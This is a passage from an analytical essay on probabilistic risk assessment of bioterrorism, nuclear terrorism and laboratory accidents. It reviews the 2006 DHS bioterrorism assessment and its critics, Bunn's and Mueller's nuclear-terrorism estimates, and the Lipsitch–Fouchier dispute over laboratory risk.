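The way the simulation draws the rates determines whether their errors are independent or shared. Drawing each rate separately makes the errors independent. To make them fully shared, the simulation must draw one value in each round and use it for all twenty pathways, as EPRI recommends for components whose failure rates come from the same data. For the mixed case, it draws one shared factor in each round and a separate factor for each pathway, and multiplies them. Software that makes a fresh draw for every input makes all the errors independent, even if nobody chose that assumption.

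Very wide distributions also make a simulated mean less reliable. In the example of two steps with one shared uncertainty, a few extreme draws supply much of the mean, and a simulation can easily contain too many or too few of them. With 10,000 draws, the typical sampling error in that mean is more than a quarter of its value. Medians stabilize with far fewer draws, so a simulation can appear to have converged while its mean is still changing. Analysts can catch this by rerunning the simulation with different random numbers or by checking its result for a simple part of the model against the exact formula.

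### The largest risk and the largest uncertainty

The analyst can't use this model to decide which pathways deserve attention, because all twenty have the same mean and each contributes 5% of the expected total. The true rates are probably far from equal, and a few pathways may well account for most of the real risk. In a typical draw with independent errors, the largest rate is about 0.13% a year, more than a quarter of the total, but which pathway is largest varies from draw to draw.

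Changing two of the pathways separates the question of risk from the question of uncertainty. Let the first be well studied, with a median of 0.2% and an error factor of only 1.5. Let the second be poorly understood, with the old median of 0.01% but an error factor of 30. If all errors are independent, the contributions are:

| Pathways | Mean rate per year | Share of expected total | Share of variance |
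|---|---|---|---|
| One well-studied pathway | 0.21% | 27% | under 1% |
| One poorly understood pathway | 0.08% | 11% | 86% |
| The other eighteen together | 0.48% | 62% | 13% |

Closing the well-studied pathway would remove over a quarter of the expected risk, provided the attackers gave up instead of moving to another. Studying it further would be almost useless, since its rate is already known well enough. Research money would be better spent on the poorly understood pathway, whose rate might be trivial or larger than all the others combined.

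Variance is a crude measure here because it gives great weight to rare extreme values. Analysts can usefully run the simulation with one input at its 5th percentile, then at its 95th, and see how far the total moves. They should do this for shared unknowns as well as for individual pathways. In the half-shared case above, learning the shared factor exactly would remove about 92% of the variance in the logarithm of the total, while learning everything particular to one pathway would remove almost none. A test that varied only one pathway at a time would therefore miss the input that matters most.

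The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes an industry standard for deciding which reactor accident sequences are significant. A sequence qualifies if it makes up more than 1% of the core-damage rate from its type of hazard, or if it is one of the most frequent sequences that together make up 95% of that rate.

The second test keeps an analyst from discarding every pathway on a long list because each one is small. If there were 200 equally likely pathways instead of twenty, each would contribute 0.5% of the total. All of them would fail the 1% test, but the 95% test would keep 190.

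The standard also applies to single events. An event counts as significant if, for example, treating it as certain would more than double the total. This can identify a step that many pathways share, such as acquiring laboratory skill, even if no single pathway looks important.

How much a long list of tiny pathways matters depends on how its combined mean compares with the rates of the leading pathways. The original twenty would raise the total by only about a tenth if added to one pathway with a rate of 5% a year, but would double it if that pathway's rate were 0.5%.

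Small biases also add up over a long list. According to a separate NRC guide on changes to licensed plants, adding mean risks across types of hazard is mathematically correct, but some of the results may be biased in one direction or the other. Independent errors tend to cancel in a long sum, but errors from consistently rounding up accumulate. If an analyst doubles every small rate to be safe, the combined rate doubles too.

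People are also reluctant to write down very small numbers. Someone who gives a pathway a rate of 1 in 10,000 may give the same rate to each of five variants if asked about those instead, which makes the total five times larger although the risk is the same. An analyst can test for this by merging similar pathways and asking for the rate of the merged one. If the answer is much lower than the sum of the separate rates, part of the total came from the way the analyst divided the list.

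## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006: attackers who choose their pathway

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, after a 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending. The department used the same method as Rasmussen's reactor study three decades earlier. Rasmussen's team had left out sabotage, but every pathway in bioterrorism starts with somebody's decision to attack.

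The full assessment is secret. Outsiders know it mainly through the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 review that the department requested.

### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

The department's main product was a ranking of 28 biological agents (organisms and toxins that cause disease). The officials who would use the assessment had asked for agents grouped by risk. The assessment's event tree had 17 stages, roughly in the order an attack would unfold. The first was how often a terrorist group would start an attempt, and later stages covered the choice of target and agent, acquisition, production, transport, the attack and its detection. The authorities might intercept or detect the attack at five of the stages, and the attackers determined the outcome at the other twelve. Separate models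 then estimated the deaths.

Four possible rates of attack, eight kinds of target and 28 agents alone make 896 combinations, and the whole tree had about a billion possible paths. Many of these ended early, for example because production failed. The smallest tree for a single agent had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

Given that attackers used a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. Each such scenario added only a few millionths of an expected death, so the risk from an agent came from the sum of its scenarios.

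A group of experts agreed on an expected value for each branch probability, apparently with some guidance about the range. The team then converted each value into a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one. Many probabilities depended on what happened at earlier stages, so each agent required at least 5,448 of them. According to the National Research Council, most of the experts worked for Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the model. The department has said that intelligence analysts provided the judgements about terrorists' choices.

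For each agent, a computer drew a value for every branch probability, calculated the expected deaths from the resulting tree, and repeated this 500 times. It used Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from each, so that the draws cover the whole range. The team reported each agent's mean expected deaths, with the 5th and 95th percentiles. They then divided every figure by the total risk, so that the 28 means added up to 1.

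### Washburn's memorandum

The Council's committee invited Alan Washburn, an emeritus professor of operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School, to check the mathematics. In *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), Washburn compared the department's event tree with an ordinary one, in which the branch probabilities are fixed.

The department's tree began with rates instead of probabilities, and he considered this harmless. If one kind of incident happens 0.1 times a year and another 0.3 times, then incidents happen 0.4 times a year and a quarter of them are of the rarer kind. An ordinary tree can start from the total rate and that fraction.

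The department had also allowed for groups that keep attacking until someone stops them, but Washburn found a mistake in how it did so. If each further attack succeeds with probability s, and the first failure ends the series, then a successful attack leads to an average of s/(1 − s) more. When s is 0.9, that is nine more attacks, or ten in all. The National Research Council showed that the department's formula gave 1.25 and that its attempted correction gave 91.

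The Department of Homeland Security conceded this error, but no other, in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), a rebuttal to a draft of the review. It said the error could not affect the results, because they showed each agent's risk only as a share of the total. That is correct if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor. Washburn also objected that even the correct average isn't enough to calculate the distribution of deaths. Multiplying the death toll of one attack by ten gives the right mean for ten attacks but the wrong spread, because the attacks would not all be equally deadly.

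Washburn's most important criticism concerned the experts' distributions for the branch probabilities. The probabilities at any branching point must add up to 1, so experts can't set their distributions independently. With two branches, one distribution must be the mirror image of the other. With more branches, Washburn believed, the Department of Homeland Security's procedure reproduced the experts' distribution only for the first branch and never used their distribution for the last. The department replied that it had turned each choice among more than two branches into a series of two-way splits. This guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1, which Washburn had already accepted, but it doesn't guarantee that each probability has the spread the experts intended.

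He then showed that the analysis could do without these distributions. Let Y be the number of deaths that one agent causes in an incident, and θ the full set of branch probabilities. Then, for any number of deaths y:

P(Y ≤ y) = E[P(Y ≤ y | θ)] = P(Y ≤ y | E[θ])

The first equality averages over everything the experts are unsure about. The second replaces each uncertain probability with its mean. This is valid because the department drew the probabilities at different branching points independently and no scenario uses the same probability twice, so the mean of each product is the product of the means. A single calculation with mean values therefore gives the exact average that the 500 sampled trees approximate. The National Research Council recommended this simplification.

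The proof assumes that the steps are independent. If one unknown, such as attackers' skill, affects several steps, the product of the means is too low, as in the constructed model's two-step example. The department's own sampling also left out this effect because it drew each step separately, so Washburn's shortcut made the 2006 model no less accurate. The shortcut would give wrong answers in a model that included shared unknowns.

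The Department of Homeland Security defended the distributions as a way to show leaders how uncertain the ranking was. It argued that officials might otherwise have accepted a ranked list as sound. That is a good reason to keep some measure of uncertainty, but Washburn doubted that the published ranges were the right measure. They reflected only the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities, with chance averaged out. If the experts had been certain of every probability, each agent's range would have shrunk to a single number, even though an attack could still have killed nobody or thousands. The ranges were therefore too narrow for anyone who wanted to guard against a small chance of a very large death toll. He thought this mattered most for contagious agents, whose death tolls vary the most.

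Washburn also questioned how the department had estimated which agent attackers would choose. These estimates had a large effect on the ranking because, according to the National Research Council, the three most likely agents accounted for 80% of the probability. The tree needed 896 such estimates, so instead of asking experts for each one, the department asked them for a single number per agent about the known preferences of terrorists. It set an agent's number to zero wherever the agent didn't suit the target, and rescaled the other agents' numbers to add up to 1.

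This shortcut can produce probabilities the experts didn't intend. Suppose they think attackers are equally likely to choose either of two agents, but one agent can be used against only one of two equally likely targets. After rescaling, attackers choose that agent half the time against that target and never against the other, so its overall probability is 25% instead of the experts' 50%. The department also adjusted the numbers for lethality, which the experts might already have considered.

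Solving a separate tree for each agent caused a further problem. Because the choice of agent was the third stage, the probabilities of the two earlier stages had to be recalculated for each agent with Bayes' theorem, and Washburn found nothing in the documents to show that the department had done so. He concluded that the method was not yet as rigorous as the 2004 directive required, but he also called the work "a remarkable accomplishment" given the time available.

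### A ranking without a scale

Dividing every risk by the total also removed information that officials needed. In the National Research Council's example, better detectors and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, but every number in the ranking stays the same. Officials also couldn't tell from the ranking whether the total was one expected death a decade or a thousand a year.

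The Department of Homeland Security answered that the White House staff who used the assessment had wanted relative risk, and that removing the normalisation would be a "push of a button" change. Relative figures are enough to decide which agent to study first, but they don't help decide whether a precaution is worth its cost or how much to spend on biodefence instead of something else.

Ranking agents individually also makes it easy to overlook measures that work against many of them. Washburn pointed out that some actions might work against all contagious diseases, yet look unattractive because most of those diseases ranked low. Suppose the top agent accounts for 15% of the total risk and ten low-ranked agents account for 2% each. Halving the risk from the top agent removes 7.5% of the total, while a single measure that halves the risk from all ten low-ranked agents removes 10%.

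The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the full review, also criticised models "with fidelity far exceeding existing data". The committee wanted the department to drop the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, and to merge others, such as some of the five production stages. More stages can help if intelligence agencies have separate evidence about each, but otherwise the experts only have more numbers to guess.

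### Substitution

The committee's most basic objection was that the department had modelled attackers' decisions as chance events. The 2006 tree gave each agent a fixed probability of being chosen, just as an engineer might give a pump a fixed probability of failing. If scientists discovered that one agent was far more dangerous than they had thought, the estimated deaths would change, but the probability that attackers chose it would stay the same. New defences would not change that probability either. The National Research Council argued that these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis instead of inputs.

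Fixed probabilities can still give a reasonable estimate of today's risk if the experts are right about what attackers now prefer. They are much less reliable for estimating how much a defence would reduce that risk, because attackers may switch to another pathway when one closes (substitution).

Suppose attackers have three pathways, which succeed with probabilities of 10%, 8% and 6%. If attackers are spread evenly, 8% of attempts succeed. If the defender closes the 10% pathway and the attackers on it simply vanish, successes fall to 4.7% of the original number of attempts, a reduction of 42%. But if every attacker picks the best pathway open, the success rate starts at 10% and falls only to 8%, a reduction of 20%. Other measures compare differently:

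| Measure | Attackers spread evenly, none switch | Every attacker picks the best open pathway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 10% |
| Close the 10% pathway | 4.7% (down 42%) | 8% (down 20%) |
| Close the 6% pathway | 6% (down 25%) | 10% (no change) |
| Cut every success rate by a quarter | 6% (down 25%) | 7.5% (down 25%) |

Closing the attackers' best pathway is the most effective measure if they don't switch to another. If they do, it is better to make every pathway a little harder, for example by improving the medical response to any attack.

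A defence can achieve less against attackers who are not perfectly informed. If attackers are spread evenly across the three pathways and those on the closed one divide equally between the other two, the success rate falls from 8% to 7%, a reduction of only 12.5%. The defence may achieve more if some attackers give up. If every attacker had preferred the 10% pathway and a quarter of them quit when it closed, successes would fall by 40%. Past attacks reveal little about how many would quit, since they show which pathways people chose while those pathways were open.

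### Decision trees and games

The Council's review proposed several models in which attackers make choices. In a decision tree, unlike an event tree, some of the branching points are decisions. The analyst works backwards from the outcomes and assumes that at each decision the attacker takes the branch that serves him best. The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, developed a model of this kind for bioterrorism.

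Game theory adds a defender who chooses first and expects the attacker to respond. In the three-pathway example, suppose the defender can remove six percentage points from the success rates. Taking all six from the 10% pathway lowers it to 4%, but the attacker then uses the 8% pathway. Taking four points from the 10% pathway and two from the 8% pathway leaves all three at 6%, which is the best the defender can do. If attackers were spread evenly across the pathways and never reacted, the two plans would be equally good, since each lowers the average success rate from 8% to 6%.

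The Department of Homeland Security objected that these models assume attackers know too much. Biological attacks involve many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the department noted that even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believe will happen, which nobody had. The National Research Council acknowledged that its approach would produce an estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

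The department also said it had accounted for the attackers' intelligence, because its analysts considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. But this approach doesn't solve the problem of substitution, because the analysts' estimates stayed fixed when the model was used to test a new defence.

The department was most upset by the committee's overall verdict. An interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", but the draft of the final review recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected the deficiencies. The department replied that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel agreed with 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the details of the event tree, but weaker evidence that the ranking was right,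 because both methods could have relied on the same mistaken judgements about attackers.

### What attackers know and analysts don't

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis* between people from the original dispute, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the department's assessment. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities. They agreed that terrorists' ability to adapt to defences is a major difficulty, and suggested game theory among other tools that might help. But they considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk, calculated as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the harm if it does. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether they concern a terrorist or a machine.

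Gerald Brown, who had served on the Council's committee, disagreed. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses small invented examples to show how the formula can fail. In one of them, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker sees the list and chooses the middle one, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two seem too hard. Any ranking the experts produce will then be wrong. The logic is sound, but it applies only if attackers can learn or guess the results, and the 2006 results were secret.

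Another of their examples does not depend on the analysis leaking. An attacker can try attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or B, which has a 60% chance. With no defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or less thoroughly for both, which cuts the death toll from either to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B would prepare heavily for B.

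Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. He uses B if it would, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise tries A. Preparing only for B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Preparing for both saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out. For this situation Brown and Cox recommended robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

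| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing for both is the robust choice, since its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker can't learn anything useful, preparing for both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths, so a defender with good evidence that attackers are poorly informed might reasonably reject it.

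By Brown and Cox's own numbers, the chance of a successful attack is 72% when the attacker can research both attacks, compared with 60% when he can't do any research. They also claimed that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both, because he then sometimes calls off the attempt, but he calls off only attempts that would have failed.

Past success rates can mislead defenders too. In an invented record of about 2,100 attacks, type A seems four times as likely to succeed as type B:

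| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Yet both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen defences against type A, and might push the elite attackers towards type B, at which they nearly always succeed. As in the earlier two-stage example with skilled and unskilled attackers, the average doesn't show who is attempting what.

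Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work for real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take into account facts that only the attackers know. They added that a single counterexample can disprove a general claim. A counterexample does disprove the claim that the formula always works, but it doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice.

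They also doubted that experts could forecast attacks at all, and pointed to a US military project for predicting political crises. Simple models came close to the project's target of 80% accuracy largely by predicting that existing conflicts would continue, but such models miss every new conflict. Any forecast of rare attacks has a similar problem, since someone who always predicts no attack is nearly always right.

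The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. A defender can assign probabilities to what an attacker might discover, as in the two-attack example, where B has a 60% chance of being chosen. Brown and Cox accepted that analysts could model this with decision trees or game trees. But their examples show that a single estimate of each attack's probability can't be used to judge every possible defence.

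### Changes for the 2008 assessment

By the time the review appeared, the Department of Homeland Security had changed parts of its method for the 2008 assessment. The department said it had corrected the formula for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and harm to agriculture. It also revised how it calculated relative risk, with help from a committee member, but still didn't report absolute figures.

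In other respects the model was becoming more complex, against the committee's advice. The National Research Council described plans to add more agents, including engineered and emerging ones, and to model the spread of infections in more detail. A 2007 directive had also asked the department for a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, updated at least every two years.

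The Department of Homeland Security postponed modelling attackers' choices. It planned to begin exploring other models in the 2009 fiscal year and had budgeted for several decision analysis projects. On its website, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future updates.

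## Nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents: similar arithmetic, opposite totals

The inputs to the 2006 bioterrorism assessment were secret, so critics could check its method but not its numbers. Two analysts of nuclear terrorism did publish their inputs, and both multiplied the probabilities of the steps in an attack. One estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the other estimated a chance of less than one in a million per attempt. A few years later, scientists who made similar calculations about laboratory accidents disagreed by a far larger factor.

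### Bunn's four routes and Mueller's twenty barriers

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, started with the number of attackers. He supposed that two groups in the world wanted a nuclear weapon and had some chance of getting one. Each had a 30% chance in any year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year. Every attempt took one of four routes:

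| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%. Bunn then estimated that a successful group would have a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The probability that an attempt leads to a nuclear explosion is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

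Bunn presented these values as one plausible set and invited readers to try their own. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which works out to a 10% to 20% chance per year for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Without that allowance, the ten-year risk would be 11% to 21%. He had much less evidence for the success rates.

In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2010), the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers on what he considered terrorists' most promising route to a nuclear attack. They would have to obtain the material for a bomb, move it, recruit a skilled and loyal team, build the bomb in secret and get it to the target. Mueller calculated that with a 50% chance of passing each barrier, which he thought heavily biased in their favour, they would pass all 20 less than once in a million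 attempts. With a one in three chance at each, which he called somewhat more realistic, the odds fell to one in 3.5 billion.

The result is extremely sensitive to the number he chose:

| Chance at each barrier | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

Nobody has good enough evidence to tell whether the chance of overcoming each barrier is 50% or 70%, yet the choice changes the total by a factor of more than 800.

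Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Yet Bunn gave his three steps (acquiring, building and delivering) an average chance of about 38%, lower than Mueller's 50%. Mueller's total is smaller because he counted more steps. With only three steps at 50%, his odds would have been 1 in 8.

The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the number of steps. Listing more steps can reveal real obstacles, but each one then covers less of the task and should be more likely to succeed. If an analyst splits Bunn's 40% chance of building a bomb into seven equally difficult steps, each should have about an 88% chance of success.

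Mueller also compared his odds with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which terrorists have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of launching a nuclear or massive biological attack. But Mueller's odds are per attempt, and ten attempts a year at one in a million each would produce the same annual chance as in Sunstein's example.

### Skill, retries and detours

Some writers on forecasting use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting the tiny result of multiplying them. That result is often too low, partly because skill helps at many stages, as in the earlier two-stage example.

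Suppose that 1% of groups are very capable and have a 90% chance of passing each barrier, while the rest have just under 50%. The average chance of passing the first barrier is 50%, as in Mueller's chain. But about 80% of the groups that reach the eleventh barrier are capable ones, so the average chance there is 82%. A randomly chosen group has a 1 in 820 chance of passing all twenty barriers, almost 1,300 times higher than if every group had a 50% chance at each. An analyst's uncertainty has the same effect when it is shared across the steps, as in the constructed model.

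Mueller could answer that he meant each 50% to apply to a group that had already passed every earlier barrier. His multiplication would then be correct, but 50% would probably be too low for the late barriers, since any group that reached them would be unusually competent. His argument is stronger where success depends on luck or on other people. He stressed that the plot would need many confederates, and a group's technical skill would do little to stop one of them from informing on it.

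A simple chain also leaves out retries. If a group can try each barrier twice, with a 50% chance each time, it has a 75% chance of passing each barrier, and its chance of passing all twenty rises to 1 in 315. With three tries at each, it is 1 in 14, which is higher than Bunn's figure. A second, independent way past a barrier has the same effect as a second try. Some failures end the plot, for example because the police arrest everyone. If half of failures do, and the group can retry without limit after the others, its chance of passing all twenty barriers is about 1 in 3,300.

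In the 1990s, the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly pursued nuclear weapons by several routes, including attempts to hire foreign scientists and buy foreign technology, according to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024). All of these attempts failed despite the cult's persistence. But the cult also made chemical weapons and used them in Tokyo, a detour that a model of nuclear terrorism alone leaves out.

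### Counting the same attempt twice

Analysts can also overestimate the total by counting overlapping pathways separately. Bunn's four shares add up to 100% because each attempt takes exactly one route. An analyst who modelled the routes one at a time might assume that both groups try each one at the full rate of 0.6 attempts a year. This would raise the ten-year risk estimate from 29% to about 73%, which would be right only if the groups made four times as many attempts.

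Categories can also overlap. If outsiders and an insider cooperated in a theft, Bunn counted it only as an insider theft. Black-market material mostly comes from earlier thefts, so he treated thefts by people without links to terrorists as part of the black-market route.

Even so, Bunn counted the rate of attempts twice in an example of how policy could reduce the risk. He imagined a counterterrorism effort that removes 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed, and calculated that the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 9.4%. But he applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4%, which already includes the rate of attempts, and then applied the rate again. Applying the cut to the risk of 5.6% per attempt instead gives a ten-year risk of about 15%. Bunn also calculated that better security at nuclear sites could reduce the ten-year risk to 14%. Counterterrorism looks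 clearly better by his printed figures, but after the correction the two policies are about equally effective.

### Accidents per laboratory

Some earlier models gave every site with nuclear material a fixed chance of theft, so the total risk rose with the number of sites. Bunn rejected this assumption because a few groups can make only a few attempts, however many sites there are. The assumption is reasonable for laboratory accidents, since every laboratory that handles a dangerous virus adds a chance of a mistake.

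In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other respiratory viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a short calculation. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible influenza virus would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Because such a pandemic could kill a large share of the people it infected, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths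 per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons the estimate could be too low or too high. The 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, while the four infections came only from level 3, so the true rate at that level was higher. But laboratories that did these experiments often took extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people.

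### Once in 33 billion years

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did such experiments, objected that the estimate ignored these precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same accident reports and lowered the estimated risk for each precaution in turn. He concluded that his laboratory, where ten people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

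Measured per laboratory-year, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap is the product of seven factors:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per person with access | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and other precautions | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 |
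| Quarantine | 100 |
| Lower transmissibility of the laboratory virus | 2 |

The first four make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. The three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that the size of the first was unknown and that he had assumed it was at least 10. For quarantine, he reasoned that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet one at most.

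Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factors for precautions and quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs, if given in time, would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting the same protection twice. The laboratories behind the 0.2% figure already used vaccines and prompt treatment for many of their pathogens, so the figure included part of the benefit before he reduced it.

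They also rejected his starting rate. None of the reported infections involved a virus, but by a standard statistical rule, zero events in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%. That is slightly below the 0.2% they had used. Fouchier's rate of less than 1 in 70,000 per person-year was also based on everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they went in. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded the hours people actually worked, and had three infections in 634,500 hours. For someone working full time, that is about 1% a year, or about 660 times Fouchier's upper limit.

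The most serious weakness is that several of the protections can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. The recipients had no reason to take the precautions used in the original laboratory.

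If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as it would without precautions, the chance that an average infection spreads is up to 3%, even with Fouchier's allowance for a less transmissible virus. That is up to 1,000 times his figure of 3 in 100,000, because the safeguards share a single point of failure. As with the reactor pumps, adding another safeguard that depends on noticing the exposure would hardly help.

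Fouchier based his smallest factor on the argument that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that this was possible, but replied that the argument also weakened the case for the research, because supporters had said the ferret results would help identify viruses that threaten people.

### Many laboratories and many years

A risk that is low for one laboratory can be high for the whole field. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a research programme of moderate size would pose substantial risks to human life. Lynn Klotz, who disputed Fouchier's calculation in 2015, had earlier been concerned about the field's growth. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted that 22 virologists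 had announced their interest in expanding such work.

By 2017, 14 laboratories were doing research on avian influenza viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. If all 14 had the same risk, the estimates would grow as follows:

| Estimate | One laboratory, one year | 14 laboratories, 10 years | 14 laboratories, 50 years |
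|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | 13% | 50% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 240 million | 1 in 47 million |

The last row is too favourable because Fouchier's estimate was for his own laboratory. If 13 laboratories were as safe as his and the fourteenth had a risk of 0.01% a year, nearly all of the total risk would come from the fourteenth. Fouchier supported restarting the research only in laboratories that adopted comparable precautions.

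Another estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious, and multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century. The estimate assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones, so it is too low if they are less careful.

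### What to ask of a long chain

Readers can test a long chain of probabilities, even in an unfamiliar subject, by setting every factor without data behind it to 1. Doing this to Fouchier's three round numbers changes his estimate from once in 33 billion years to once in 330,000 years. That is still a low risk for one laboratory, but the three assumptions had lowered the estimate by a factor of 100,000.

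It also helps to merge several steps into a single probability, such as the chance that a group that has acquired a weapon or the material for one will go on to detonate a bomb. Bunn's estimate was 28%. Mueller's would be 1 in 4,096 if twelve of his barriers came after that point and the group had a 50% chance of overcoming each. People may doubt both estimates, but they can argue about one probability more easily than about twelve separate barriers. They should then ask what could make several steps succeed or fail together, and how many attempts or laboratory-years the total has to cover.

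A very small risk estimate should include an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier overlooked something important and that the true risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year. That possibility adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

When an event is rare, experience is slow to show which of two models is better. No terrorist group has detonated a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn's article. If the risk had stayed at Bunn's 3.4% a year, there was a 50% chance of this, while by Mueller's odds it was almost certain, so the record favours Mueller's model by only two to one. Someone who began with equal confidence in both models should still give Bunn's a one-in-three chance of being right, and should put the risk for the coming year at about 1.1%.

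## Chemical attacks: checking an estimate against recorded events

An analyst can estimate the total risk from how often past attacks have happened and how many people they have killed, instead of adding up pathways. This method works only where attacks have already occurred. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so Righetti (2025) had to borrow comparisons from other fields in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Chemical terrorism, by contrast, has hundreds of recorded incidents, and terrorist groups have done more harm with chemical agents than with biological or radiological ones, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024).

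### Counts and casualties

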